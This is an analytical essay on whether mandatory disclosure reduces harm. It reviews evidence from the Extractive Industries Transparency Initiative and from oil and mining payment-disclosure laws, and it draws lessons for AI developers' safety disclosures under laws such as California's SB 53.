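# What Transparency Rules in Oil, Mining and Public Finance Show About Whether AI Disclosure Reduces Risk

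## What is disclosure meant to achieve in mining, oil and AI?

Disclosure means a company or government publishing information about its own activities, by choice or because a law requires it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces its use as regulation in the United States to 1906, when Congress made food companies label their ingredients accurately, and to the laws of 1933 and 1934 that made companies selling shares to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. Such rules specify what a company must publish but let it decide how to behave. Lawmakers who choose them hope that outsiders will use the information to push the company to behave better.

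The question is whether making powerful organisations publish information reduces the harm they do. Around 2000, campaigners began pressing companies and governments to publish their payments in oil, gas and mining. Researchers have since tried to measure the results, so there are now some twenty years of evidence. Developers of advanced AI now publish documents about the dangers of their systems, some of them under new laws, and the people who argued for those laws hope that this will also reduce harm.

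### Secret payments and the resource curse

An oil company that operates abroad pays the host government taxes, royalties, fees and often a "signature bonus", a lump sum, sometimes of many millions of dollars, for winning a licence. At the end of the 1990s, citizens of many producing countries could not find out how much these payments came to. Many of these countries were also poor, corrupt or at war. Researchers call this pattern the resource curse, meaning the damage that natural wealth does to a country's economy, society or politics. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds the earliest published use of the term in a 1993 work by Richard Auty. Economists began studying the subject seriously in 1995, when Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries more dependent on resource exports in 1970 had grown more slowly over the next two decades.

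Ross considers the evidence for a resource curse strongest for petroleum, which seems to keep authoritarian governments in power longer, increase certain kinds of corruption, and help trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. One old explanation is that a government funded by foreign companies has little need to tax its citizens, and so has less reason to answer to them. But Ross reports no agreement on the mechanism, and a handful of studies treat the curse as an illusion. He also notes that researchers know little about which policies might help.

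The campaign for oil companies to disclose their payments began with Angola. In 1999 the country pumped about 770,000 barrels of oil a day but ranked 160th of 174 countries on the United Nations' human development index. That year Global Witness, a London group that investigates the links between natural resources and war, argued in *A Crude Awakening* that the people around Angola's president were diverting oil money and profiting from the civil war. It asked the oil companies for "full transparency" about what they paid. By its own account, Global Witness was the first organisation to call on companies to "publish what they pay".

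According to Global Witness, BP agreed in a letter of February 2001 to publish every year its production in Angola, its total payments to the state oil company Sonangol, and its taxes. It also pointed to a signature bonus of $111,689,000 in the accounts of its Angolan subsidiary. BP backed down after Sonangol replied with a thinly veiled threat to end its licence and copied the letter to every other company operating in the country.

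Publish What You Pay's *Publishing What We Learned* concludes from this story that a company that publishes alone exposes itself, so all companies must be required to publish at once. Six London-based organisations, backed by the financier George Soros, launched the Publish What You Pay coalition on 13 June 2002. The coalition targeted companies first because stock exchange rules in their home countries could override confidentiality clauses in their contracts, and because companies feel pressure from shareholders and the press more than governments do. Its pressure on the British government led in 2003 to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a voluntary standard that requires member countries to publish data on oil, gas and mining. Payment-disclosure laws, which make companies report what they pay to governments abroad, came later.

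The coalition reasoned that if citizens know what their government receives, they can more easily watch how it spends the money, and the money can then go to reducing poverty. Two of the people who ran the campaign wrote in their history of it that transparency was no "silver bullet", and that some governments had harassed and jailed the local activists who were supposed to monitor the spending.

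### What AI developers publish, and the case for making them do so

AI developers disclose mostly prose and test results, whereas oil companies disclose sums of money. A model card is a short document on an AI model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, appears around the time of a release, and describes safety tests and safeguards. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose at a given time. Developers began publishing all of these voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish their approach to managing risk and to report certain safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's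 *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Much still stays private. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before, though they had also revised the indicators and added companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for AI disclosure laws, and SB 53 drew on it. Governor Gavin Newsom asked the group behind the report for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill. The report starts from the premise that developers know the most about what their models can do and what might go wrong, and that outsiders know much less. It cites two industries that misused a similar advantage. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research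 that smoking was harmful but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication would help because civil society (the campaign groups, journalists, researchers and local associations outside government and business) and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Governments also need the information when they buy AI systems, write rules for them and decide which company to investigate first. Bommasani and colleagues expect competition to improve safety too. If companies must publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, a company that cuts corners will stand out, and the result should be a "race to the top". They think the cost would be modest,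 since developers already produce much of this information for their own use.

The histories of tobacco and oil show the harm that concealment did, but not that a duty to publish would have prevented it. The tobacco case partly suggests otherwise. Studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer were public from the 1950s and the Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964, yet the companies still left many smokers unsure of it. The report's three short success stories concern pesticides, building codes and seat belts. In each, the government told companies what they could sell or build, so none shows disclosure working by itself. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is "often insufficient" without verification and that its effects are hard to measure. They also discuss the criticism that it can become "transparency washing", in which publication takes the place of real change.

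A different argument appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047. Their worry is less that companies will hide a known danger than that the public will be unable to deliberate at all. Companies now do most leading AI research and rarely publish it, so a system of world-changing capability could come into existence with almost nobody outside knowing. Legislators might then pass clumsy laws, or none when they needed one. The two authors propose that developers:

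- tell the public when a model under development first reaches a major new capability, perhaps through a government institute that keeps the company's name secret;
- publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive passages removed;
- accept legal protection for employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

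The safety cases are meant to let scientists find mistakes and send comments, and no regulator would have to approve them. In the paper, an additional reason for publishing the training principles is that people have a democratic right to know what powerful systems are learning to do. That reason would hold even if publication did not lower risk, so evidence about harm cannot settle it.

Some developers have argued for disclosure too. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, of July 2025, argued that required safety frameworks and system cards would help policymakers judge whether they needed further rules, and that a law would stop developers from withdrawing documents they publish voluntarily. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces a framework dated June 2026, said that the company had supported the state laws but that transparency alone was "no longer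 sufficient" because the technology was advancing too fast. Anthropic has an interest in which rules it faces, so neither statement is neutral evidence, but the second is notable because it comes from a supporter of disclosure laws.

### From publication to less harm

Both sets of advocates tend to say little about how publication leads to better behaviour. According to *Transparency in Environmental and Resource Governance*, the EITI still largely lacked an explicit and proven theory of this after two decades. Fung and colleagues offer a general theory, based on American disclosure laws, which they call the action cycle. A rule makes an organisation release new information. Users, such as customers, voters or investors, notice the information, weigh it and act differently as a result. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour, weighs it and responds.

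The cycle worked well for restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display their health inspection grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat and need no training to understand it. Research by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved across the county, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

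The action cycle reduces harm only if the information is true, someone reads and understands it, that person can respond, and the response gives the discloser enough reason to change its conduct. Several American states require hospitals to disclose medical errors, and these systems fail nearly all of these conditions. Few people are present when an error happens, so false or missing entries are hard to catch. Patients mostly ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead. Even those who read them may have little choice of hospital, because emergencies, distance and insurance decide where they go. Fung and colleagues judged these disclosure systems ineffective, although medical errors were killing between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, according to a 1999 estimate.

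AI disclosure has trouble meeting the same conditions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined laws that make developers describe their training data and found gaps between the text of the rules and changes in practice. A writer cannot learn from a general description of a dataset whether it includes a particular book, so even someone who understands the description correctly may learn nothing useful. The description is also hard to check, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it on request. Responding individually is difficult too. Bommasani and colleagues concede that people can avoid cigarettes but cannot opt out of the effects of AI on society once its use is widespread. Angolans could not opt out of their government either, so in both cases the response has to be collective, through the press, courts, elections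 or regulators. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, warn that the groups who act on the public's behalf may have aims of their own.

Suppose a government has to publish the mining royalties it receives, and there is a 0.8 chance that the figures are true. If they are, there is a 0.5 chance that someone outside the government reads and understands them. If someone does, there is a 0.5 chance that this person can respond, for example by printing a story or going to court. If they respond, there is a 0.5 chance that the response hurts officials enough to change what they do. The chance that publication changes what officials do is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

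| Situation | True | Read and understood | Reader can respond | Response costs enough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Perfectly accurate reports | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| More readers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.140 |
| Everyone who matters reads them | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Government censors the press | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
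| Censorship, perfectly accurate reports | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

Raising accuracy by 0.2 adds 0.025 to the result, while raising readership by the same amount adds 0.04, because readership started lower. The gap is much larger when one link has almost failed. Under censorship, perfect reports raise the result only from 0.01 to 0.0125, whereas lifting the censorship brings it back to 0.1. Similarly, better royalty figures alone would have done little for people in Angola, where, according to Global Witness, censorship and the suppression of civil society made it extremely difficult to call the government to account.

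These numbers are invented. Real links also affect each other, so strengthening one can weaken another. In the 1990s, investors reacted so strongly to quarterly earnings that Enron and WorldCom hid expenses to avoid reporting bad results. Strengthening one link can also help another, since an official who expects careful readers takes a greater risk by lying.

Disclosure can fail at many steps, so it probably fails often. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international policies and concluded that such rules are frequently "ineffective or counterproductive". The same research group rated others highly effective, including the restaurant grades and American corporate financial reporting. For the 2004 paper, however, the group deliberately picked mature systems with strong legal backing, so its successes are weak evidence of how a new and weakly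 enforced rule is likely to do.

### Disclosers who change in advance

Disclosure rules can also change conduct before any reader acts on the information. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions were first published, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Weil and colleagues cite similar findings for drinking water agencies. In these cases, managers guessed how customers or the press would react and acted before they did. Fung and colleagues point out that pressure can also come from inside, since a safety or environmental officer who has argued unsuccessfully for a change can use the coming embarrassment to persuade colleagues.

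This route matters for AI because a developer may run an extra test or delay a release simply because it will have to describe the decision in a system card. Such a change would leave little trace in the record of public reactions. Early changes also make the effects of disclosure harder to measure, since a researcher who compares factories before and after the first publication date will miss the cuts that managers made in the year before.

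The effect of anticipation still depends on the slower chain, though. Managers act early because they expect somebody to read the figures and make trouble. If years pass and nobody does, they have less reason to continue, and the effect would probably fade.

### Reports, conduct and harm

Disclosure can have an effect at three levels: reports, conduct and harm. It can bring about the publication of documents that would otherwise have stayed private. It can change what the discloser does, as when a ministry stops diverting royalties or an AI developer adds a safeguard. It can also reduce the number of people who are hurt or robbed. These levels follow Fung and colleagues' distinction between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Under the pollution rules, manufacturers changed their conduct by reducing the total weight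 of the chemicals they released, but some may have switched to more toxic chemicals that were not listed, and others only changed their method of estimating. Headlines about the "worst polluters" had encouraged them to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the danger.

Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. Weil and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals required to publish some patient safety measures may turn away the sickest patients, whose deaths would worsen the figures. Someone who studied only the published figures would see an improvement.

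Some levels are also easier to study than others. Counting reports is simple. Studying conduct usually requires comparing organisations that had to publish with similar ones that did not, and studying harm requires data that the organisations may have strong reasons to withhold. Ross writes that governments in oil states deliberately conceal or misreport the size of resource revenues and where they go. This is the information researchers would most need to tell whether publishing the payments had benefited the public.

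## Did joining the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative reduce corruption?

Fifty-seven countries were implementing the EITI in 2022, according to Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022). Countries join in different years and many never join, so several research teams have compared members with non-members to see whether corruption fell in the members. Members publish more than they used to, but the evidence that they became less corrupt is weak. Most estimates range from no effect to a modest improvement.

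### How a country joins

A government first announces that it will join the EITI. It then forms a multi-stakeholder group, a committee of officials and representatives of companies and civil society, which draws up a work plan setting out what the country's programme will cover. The country can then apply to become a candidate. Companies report what they paid, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two sets of figures (reconciliation). Every few years the EITI assesses each member against its standard (Validation). An international board of 20 people makes the final judgement and can suspend or expel a country that falls short. Its members come from member countries, supporting countries, civil society, companies and investors.

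Until the late 2010s, a country that passed Validation became "compliant". Countries now receive a score between "low" and "very high". Most research uses the old stages of commitment, candidacy and compliance, and a country could spend years in each. Fenton Villar (2021), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, reports that members took an average of 17 months to move from announcing their commitment to candidacy, and four more years to reach compliance. A researcher who dates membership from the announcement therefore includes years in which the country may have published nothing.

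In its early years, the standard covered little more than companies' payments to governments. It left out how officials awarded contracts and spent the revenue, although both give them chances to steal. Later versions added contracts, licences, the distribution of revenue and the real owners of companies. Most of the statistical studies cover the years before these additions, so they mainly test the earlier, narrower standard.

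Company and government reports in Nigeria revealed nearly $10 billion in missing tax and royalty payments, according to research that Fenton Villar cites. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) mentions that Nigeria recovered almost half a billion dollars of missing oil revenue. The two figures may not describe the same money, but the gap between them suggests that a government can recover much less than the reports reveal.

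### Fifty evaluations and an evidence map

Päivi Lujala, Siri Aas Rustad and Philippe Le Billon reviewed 50 evaluations of the EITI in *Has the EITI been successful?* (2017), a brief from U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption. They identified 11 goals of the EITI and found that it had done best at establishing itself and at spreading the idea that governments should publish resource revenues. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the EITI once, the G20 at least three times and the G7 or G8 ten times. It had also done fairly well at setting a reporting standard and getting members to publish on time.

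The three reviewers found little systematic evidence that the EITI had stimulated public debate, even though most people involved believed it had. Corruption may have fallen in some countries, perhaps only in those with a strong civil society, but the reviewers found little sign of a general fall among members. They left open whether the EITI had helped development. The EITI had clearly affected reports, but nobody had established much about its effects on conduct or harm.

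The review counted successes and failures without grading the studies by quality, which its writers acknowledge is a weakness. A descriptive report on one country could therefore count for as much as a statistical comparison of a hundred. The writers also thought that many evaluators had tested the EITI unfairly by checking whether a small organisation that publishes revenue figures had reduced national poverty.

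Rathinam, Finetti and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sectors*, used stricter criteria. Working for 3ie, an organisation that funds and collects impact evaluations, they accepted only studies that used an experiment or a credible comparison group, and systematic reviews of such studies. They found 20, all published after 2013. Two were systematic reviews, and the 3ie team rated its confidence in both as low. Of the 18 individual evaluations, nine concerned the EITI, and few measured incomes, violence or environmental damage.

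The studies disagree mainly because governments chose whether to join the EITI, rather than being assigned to it at random.

### How one set of figures can give four answers

Suppose an index rates corruption from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more corrupt countries, and a group of countries joins the EITI soon after 2002. Half of the countries that stay out are poor and depend on aid, like the members, and the other half are richer.

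| Group | Score in 2002 | Score in 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Poor non-members | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Richer non-members | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| All non-members | 50 | 44 | −6 |

A researcher who looks only at 2016 finds that members are ten points more corrupt than non-members. One who follows only the members finds that their corruption fell by six points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members, which gives −6 − (−6) = 0. Comparing members with only the poor non-members gives −6 − (−2) = −4, a four-point improvement relative to that group.

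Researchers have used all four approaches. Fenton Villar describes a 2009 study by Ölcer that compared scores for 2007 and found members more corrupt than other countries. Other researchers have followed trends among members alone. The comparison with similar non-members is the most convincing because the two groups started with the same scores, but it can still mislead if the members differed in some way that the table does not record.

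Members and poor non-members probably did differ. The U4 reviewers report relatively strong evidence that members receive more foreign investment and aid after joining, and they cite evaluations which suggest that governments adopt the EITI mostly under outside pressure, for example because they depend on aid or need diplomatic support. A government that joins to please donors may also carry out other reforms that donors want. Suppose those reforms alone would have lowered members' scores by three points more than poor non-members' scores fell. Members would then have improved by five points without the EITI, so only one point of the apparent four-point effect would be due to joining, and the other three would be selection bias.

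The bias can also run the other way. If governments join to repair their reputations as a scandal grows, and their scores would otherwise have risen by a point, then the EITI's true effect would be an improvement of seven points, and the comparison would understate it. The direction of the bias depends on what kind of government joins, which is hard to observe. *The Transparency Paradox*, a paper on why corrupt countries join, nonetheless concluded that the EITI reduced corruption, and credited the multi-stakeholder groups.

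### The statistical studies

Most studies that looked for a general effect found none. Corrigan's *Breaking the resource curse* (2014) compared about 200 countries using data up to 2009. It found early signs that membership protected some countries from parts of the resource curse, but little effect on corruption, democracy or political stability. Her 2017 follow-up, *The effects of increased revenue transparency in the extractives sector*, compared each country with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between members and others. It also found no statistically significant effect on corruption. Öge's *Which transparency matters?* (2016) covered 2006 to 2013 and found that members became more transparent but not significantly less corrupt.

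Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues examined how the first 16 countries to comply with the EITI performed from 1996 to 2014. On most measures, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries, according to a University of Sussex news release, *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* (Hakner, 2016). Fenton Villar objects that the study's comparison of changes between 2002 and 2014 counted recent joiners as members. If the benefits of the EITI grow with time, including countries that had belonged for only a year or two would lower the average.

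Kasekende, Abuka and Sarr (2016) tried to correct for selection bias by estimating each country's likelihood of joining together with its level of corruption, and reported a small but significant increase in corruption after joining. Fenton Villar doubts the correction. Aid and foreign investment help predict which countries join, but joining may also increase them, so the team had to use figures from before the EITI existed for some variables but not others.

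The best-known favourable result is that of Papyrakis and colleagues. They studied how much each country's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index changed from year to year between 2002 and 2011, in as many as 134 countries. The index then ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores for cleaner countries. Leaving aside their controls for income, growth, democracy and the previous year's score, they estimated:

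change in score = a + b × (mineral rents as a share of GDP) + c × (mineral rents as a share of GDP × EITI membership)

Mineral rents here are the value of oil, gas and minerals. If c is positive and larger in absolute value than the negative b, membership more than cancels the tendency of resource-rich countries to become more corrupt. For countries that had at least reached candidacy, b was −0.173 and c was 0.225. For those that had at least announced their commitment, c was 0.151 and did not quite cancel b. Among compliant countries, c fell to 0.049, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team suggested that governments work hardest as candidates, when they are still trying to earn compliant status.

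These effects are smaller than the paper's description implies. Papyrakis and colleagues describe b as the effect of a one percent difference in the share of mineral rents. That cannot be right, because a country with rents worth half its GDP would then lose more than seven points a year on a ten-point scale. The numbers make sense if the share runs from 0 to 1. In that case, a country with rents worth 20 percent of GDP would lose about 0.035 points a year outside the EITI and gain about 0.01 as a candidate. Over ten years, the difference would add up to less than half a point, about a fifth of the typical spread between countries.

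Selection bias may also affect the results. The equation has no separate term for membership, because membership overlapped too closely with the combined term, so c may reflect other differences between members and non-members. Corrigan (2017) compared each country only with itself over time, but the team rejected this approach, arguing that resource wealth and democracy change too little from year to year for it to work. When they measured resource wealth per person instead of as a share of GDP, three of the four estimates of the EITI's effect were no longer statistically significant.

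Fenton Villar's study comes closest to the comparison with similar non-members in the example. He compared corruption in 2002 and 2016 in 78 developing countries, 33 of which had committed to the EITI, using the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 questions from 17 surveys. A plain difference-in-differences showed members improving by 0.025 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between countries) more than non-members, which is almost nothing.

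However, the two groups already differed in 2002, by about 0.8 standard deviations in income and aid and by nearly as much in corruption. Fenton Villar therefore gave more weight to the non-members that resembled members, until the weighted group matched the members on characteristics such as income, aid, resource rents, press freedom and past corruption. Members improved by 0.347 standard deviations more than this group, a statistically significant difference. With a difference of that size, about 64 percent of members would have a lower corruption score than the average comparison country, against 50 percent if membership made no difference. For the 21 compliant members, the difference was 0.391 standard deviations.

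He then ran the same comparison on the years from 1997 to 2002, before the EITI existed, when a sound method should find no difference. The unweighted method failed this test because members had already drifted 0.038 standard deviations towards more corruption relative to non-members, while the weighted method passed. This is a good reason to prefer the weighted result, but the earlier drift does not explain most of the gap between the two estimates. If it had continued at the same rate from 2002 to 2016, it would have reached about 0.11 standard deviations, and correcting for it would raise the unweighted estimate only to about 0.13. The rest of the 0.347 depends on which of the 45 non-members a researcher treats as comparable to the members.

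Fenton Villar also calculated that an unrecorded factor would need to more than double a country's likelihood of joining to overturn his result. He considers the result reasonably safe by the usual standards, but a new government determined to please donors might well have that large an effect.

In *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America*, López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini (2020) studied Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago separately. They compared each country with a "synthetic" version, a weighted mixture of non-members whose combined corruption score had followed the real country's before it joined. On one index, synthetic Colombia was 31 percent Venezuela and 25 percent South Africa, and most of the rest was Fiji, Jordan and Latvia. The researchers attributed any gap between the real and synthetic scores after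 Colombia joined in 2013 to the EITI. They also built synthetic versions of countries that never joined, to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

López-Cazar and colleagues produced 42 estimates, using three corruption measures and up to three stages of membership. Twenty-seven showed no significant gap between a country and its twin, even at the lenient 10% significance level. Of the other 15, 11 showed more corruption in the country than in its twin, and four showed less. Nine of the 15 came from Trinidad and Tobago, where the measures contradicted each other: corruption among ordinary officials fell below the twin's after the country became a candidate, while a broader index stayed worse throughout. All the gaps were small. The researchers concluded that joining had not substantially reduced corruption in any of the five countries.

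The method can mislead because a mixture of countries that resembled Colombia until 2013 may stop resembling it for reasons unrelated to the EITI, such as a crisis in Venezuela. Results from five middle-income countries are also weak evidence about the poor, aid-dependent African states that made up most of the early membership. In 2017, Fenton Villar and Papyrakis applied the same method to one of those states, Zambia, and found a significant fall in corruption scores.

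| Study | Countries and period | Comparison | Corruption measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigan, 2014 | About 200, to 2009 | Members and non-members | Control of Corruption index | Little effect |
| Kasekende and colleagues | Worldwide | Members and non-members, with a model of who joins | Control of Corruption index | Small increase in corruption |
| Sovacool and colleagues | First 16 compliant countries, 1996–2014 | Before and during compliance, and other countries | Control of Corruption index | No significant change |
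| Papyrakis and colleagues | Up to 134, 2002–2011 | Resource-rich members and non-members | Corruption Perceptions Index | Improvement, largest for candidates |
| Fenton Villar | 78 developing countries, 2002 and 2016 | Non-members weighted to resemble members | Bayesian Corruption Indicator | Improvement of 0.347 standard deviations; 0.025 without weights |
| López-Cazar and colleagues | Five in Latin America, 2002–2017 | A synthetic twin for each country | Three indices | Mostly no effect |

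Fenton Villar's weighted estimate deserves more trust than the simple comparisons that found no effect, because he dealt with the problem that most clearly distorts them. Still, it is a single estimate that depends on the weights, and the country-by-country method did not reproduce it in Latin America. The evidence fits a modest average improvement in corruption scores, with large differences between countries, about as well as it fits no improvement, but it does not fit a large improvement.

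### What the corruption scores measure

These researchers used indices of how corrupt a country appears to experts, business people and survey respondents, rather than measuring theft. The indices match closely on which countries are corrupt but much less on whether a given country is improving. Fenton Villar reports that the Bayesian Corruption Indicator and its main alternatives correlate above 0.9 for countries' averages but below 0.5 for changes within countries, and the EITI studies depend on those changes. The World Bank also warns against comparing its Control of Corruption scores across years, because the scale shifts annually.

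Perceptions of corruption can change when a government signs up, before any official behaves differently. The Zambian government said publicly that it wanted to join partly to correct misconceptions about corruption, and Zambia's scores fell between the announcement and candidacy. Fenton Villar found no sign that the improvement grew with years of membership. Both findings would be expected if joining mainly improved a country's reputation. They are also compatible with real early reforms, since a government has to set up its group and work plan before it can become a candidate, and some took four years to do so.

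Disclosure can also make a country look more corrupt. If the reports reveal missing royalties, a newspaper reader may conclude that corruption has increased when officials have started to steal less. A study that relies on perceptions would then record a success of the EITI as a failure.

The indices also cover the whole state, including the police, courts and customs, so a less corrupt oil ministry may hardly affect a country's score. López-Cazar and colleagues looked for a narrower measure and found the Resource Governance Index, which is limited to oil, gas and mining, but it covers too few countries and years for their method. So even if members' scores did improve, nobody has shown that better protection of resource revenues caused the improvement.

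### The independent evaluation of 2022

In 2021 the EITI's board decided to commission an independent evaluation, and the secretariat awarded the contract to the consultancies Voconiq and Square Circle. They interviewed 176 people in ten countries and surveyed 137 "insiders" from 50 countries who already worked with or followed the EITI. They also surveyed citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria, though their report gives the number surveyed as both 3,107 and 2,879. They published most of their data and tried to reach people beyond the usual contacts.

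Voconiq and Square Circle judged the EITI effective in increasing transparency, giving civil society more room to take part and promoting accountability, although serious problems remained. Interviewees in the Democratic Republic of the Congo described the time before the country joined as one of "total opacity". Interviewees in all the countries regarded the multi-stakeholder groups as one of the EITI's greatest strengths, since ministers, companies and campaigners had few other places to meet. Voconiq and Square Circle concluded that in many countries resource data would not be published or discussed at all without the EITI.

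That conclusion depends on what would have happened without the EITI, which the evaluators could not test because they had no comparison group. It rests on the beliefs of people who take part in the EITI, many of whom have invested years in it or draw a salary from it. The insider survey averaged fewer than three respondents per country, too few to describe opinion in any one country. The evaluators said they relied on perceptions because many member countries lack consistent data. That is a fair reason to collect opinions, but the opinions still don't show that corruption fell.

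Opinions are better evidence on matters that participants can observe directly, such as whether meetings take place, whether officials answer questions and whether anyone uses the reports. Participants' criticisms are also more credible than their praise, because they have less reason to exaggerate them. Voconiq and Square Circle found few examples of EITI reports explicitly revealing corruption, although many people thought the process had made corruption less acceptable. People also told them that many companies treated participation as a matter of compliance, that some local officials and campaigners had never heard of the EITI, and that the growing list of requirements sometimes led to reporting for its own sake. The citizens they surveyed cared more about safety, local jobs and environmental damage than about financial transparency.

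The evaluators also asked how publication was supposed to improve people's lives. The most common answer was that transparency makes accountability possible, accountability improves how officials manage resources, and better management pays for development. Many interviewees treated transparency and accountability as the final result rather than as steps toward development. The evaluators called this theory contested and said it varied from country to country. They cited three rival versions, in which the EITI works by shaming wrongdoers, by informing public debate, or by helping officials fix technical faults in their systems.

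The secretariat had long avoided choosing between theories of how the EITI works. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (2017), report that it preferred to let governments, companies and campaigners agree on small practical steps rather than argue about distant goals. This may have helped to keep them cooperating, but it makes failure hard to identify. A country where no newspaper prints the figures has gained nothing if the EITI works by shaming, but it may have gained a good deal if the EITI works by technical repair, for example because an auditor found and corrected a difference in how two ministries recorded the same royalty.

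## Did laws that make companies report payments change what they paid?

Studies of the EITI are hard to interpret because governments chose to join and corruption scores mostly reflect reputation. Payment-disclosure laws allow a better test. A company's home country imposes them, so the host government has no say, and they took effect in different countries in different years. Researchers can also measure the payments directly. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter 2020) found that companies under these laws paid host governments about 12 percent more than they otherwise would have. These companies also invested less, and competitors that did not have to report partly took their place.

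### What European and Canadian law requires

In 2013 the European Union adopted two directives that make large oil, gas, mining and logging companies publish what they pay to governments. One applies to companies registered in Europe and the other to any company, including foreign ones, listed on the EU's regulated stock exchanges. According to the OECD, a company must report if it exceeds two of three limits: €20 million in assets, €40 million in turnover and 250 employees. Canada passed a similar law in 2014.

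Companies must report their payments within six months of the end of each financial year. They must break them down by the government body that received them, by project, and by type, such as taxes, royalties, licence fees and bonuses. The reporting threshold is €100,000 a year in the EU and 100,000 Canadian dollars in Canada.

A government that stays out of the EITI still cannot stop a company from filing a report in London or Toronto. The project figures in these reports also make a bad deal harder to hide. Suppose an EITI report shows that a company paid a country $50 million, and the company's own report divides this into $30 million for one oil field, $19 million for a second and $1 million for a third. If the third field produces as much oil as the second, a journalist can see that something may be wrong, which the total would not show. Company reports also appear sooner than EITI reports,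 which the OECD says usually come out at least two years after the payments. And a company in BP's position in Angola can now answer that it has to publish, and that its European competitors do too.

The laws still leave gaps. STAR Collective's *Accounting and the mitigation of the resource curse* (2020), a study by academics from several European universities, examined 245 reports from 19 EU countries. In the first year, 24 percent of companies did not name the government body they had paid, and 19 percent did not in the second. The directives let companies treat "substantially interconnected" agreements as one project, and a significant number used this to merge projects that they could arguably have reported separately. Nobody keeps a list of the companies that have to report, so a missing report is hard to notice. The OECD says that the law does not require an audit, and the STAR study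 found that few companies had paid for one, although Rauter writes that auditors review the European reports. Publish What You Pay funded the STAR study. This may have encouraged its positive overall verdict on the laws, but it is no reason to doubt the faults it found.

### Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act

The United States passed a payment-disclosure law before Europe or Canada did, but its oil companies published their first reports under it only in 2024. Senators Richard Lugar and Ben Cardin proposed the law, and Congress passed it in 2010 as Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1504 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to write the rule for companies to follow.

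The SEC issued its first rule in 2012. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, sued with the US Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups. They argued that the SEC had not weighed the costs properly and that the reports would reveal sensitive business information. In 2013 a federal judge struck the rule down and told the SEC to reconsider whether every report had to be public and whether to exempt countries that forbid disclosure. The SEC issued a second rule in 2016. In February 2017 Congress cancelled it under a law that lets Congress overturn recent regulations, and President Trump signed the cancellation. Section 1504 remained in force, so the SEC had to write another rule. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a former commissioner spent half his time meeting oil company lobbyists. In December 2020 the SEC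 approved a third rule by three votes to two.

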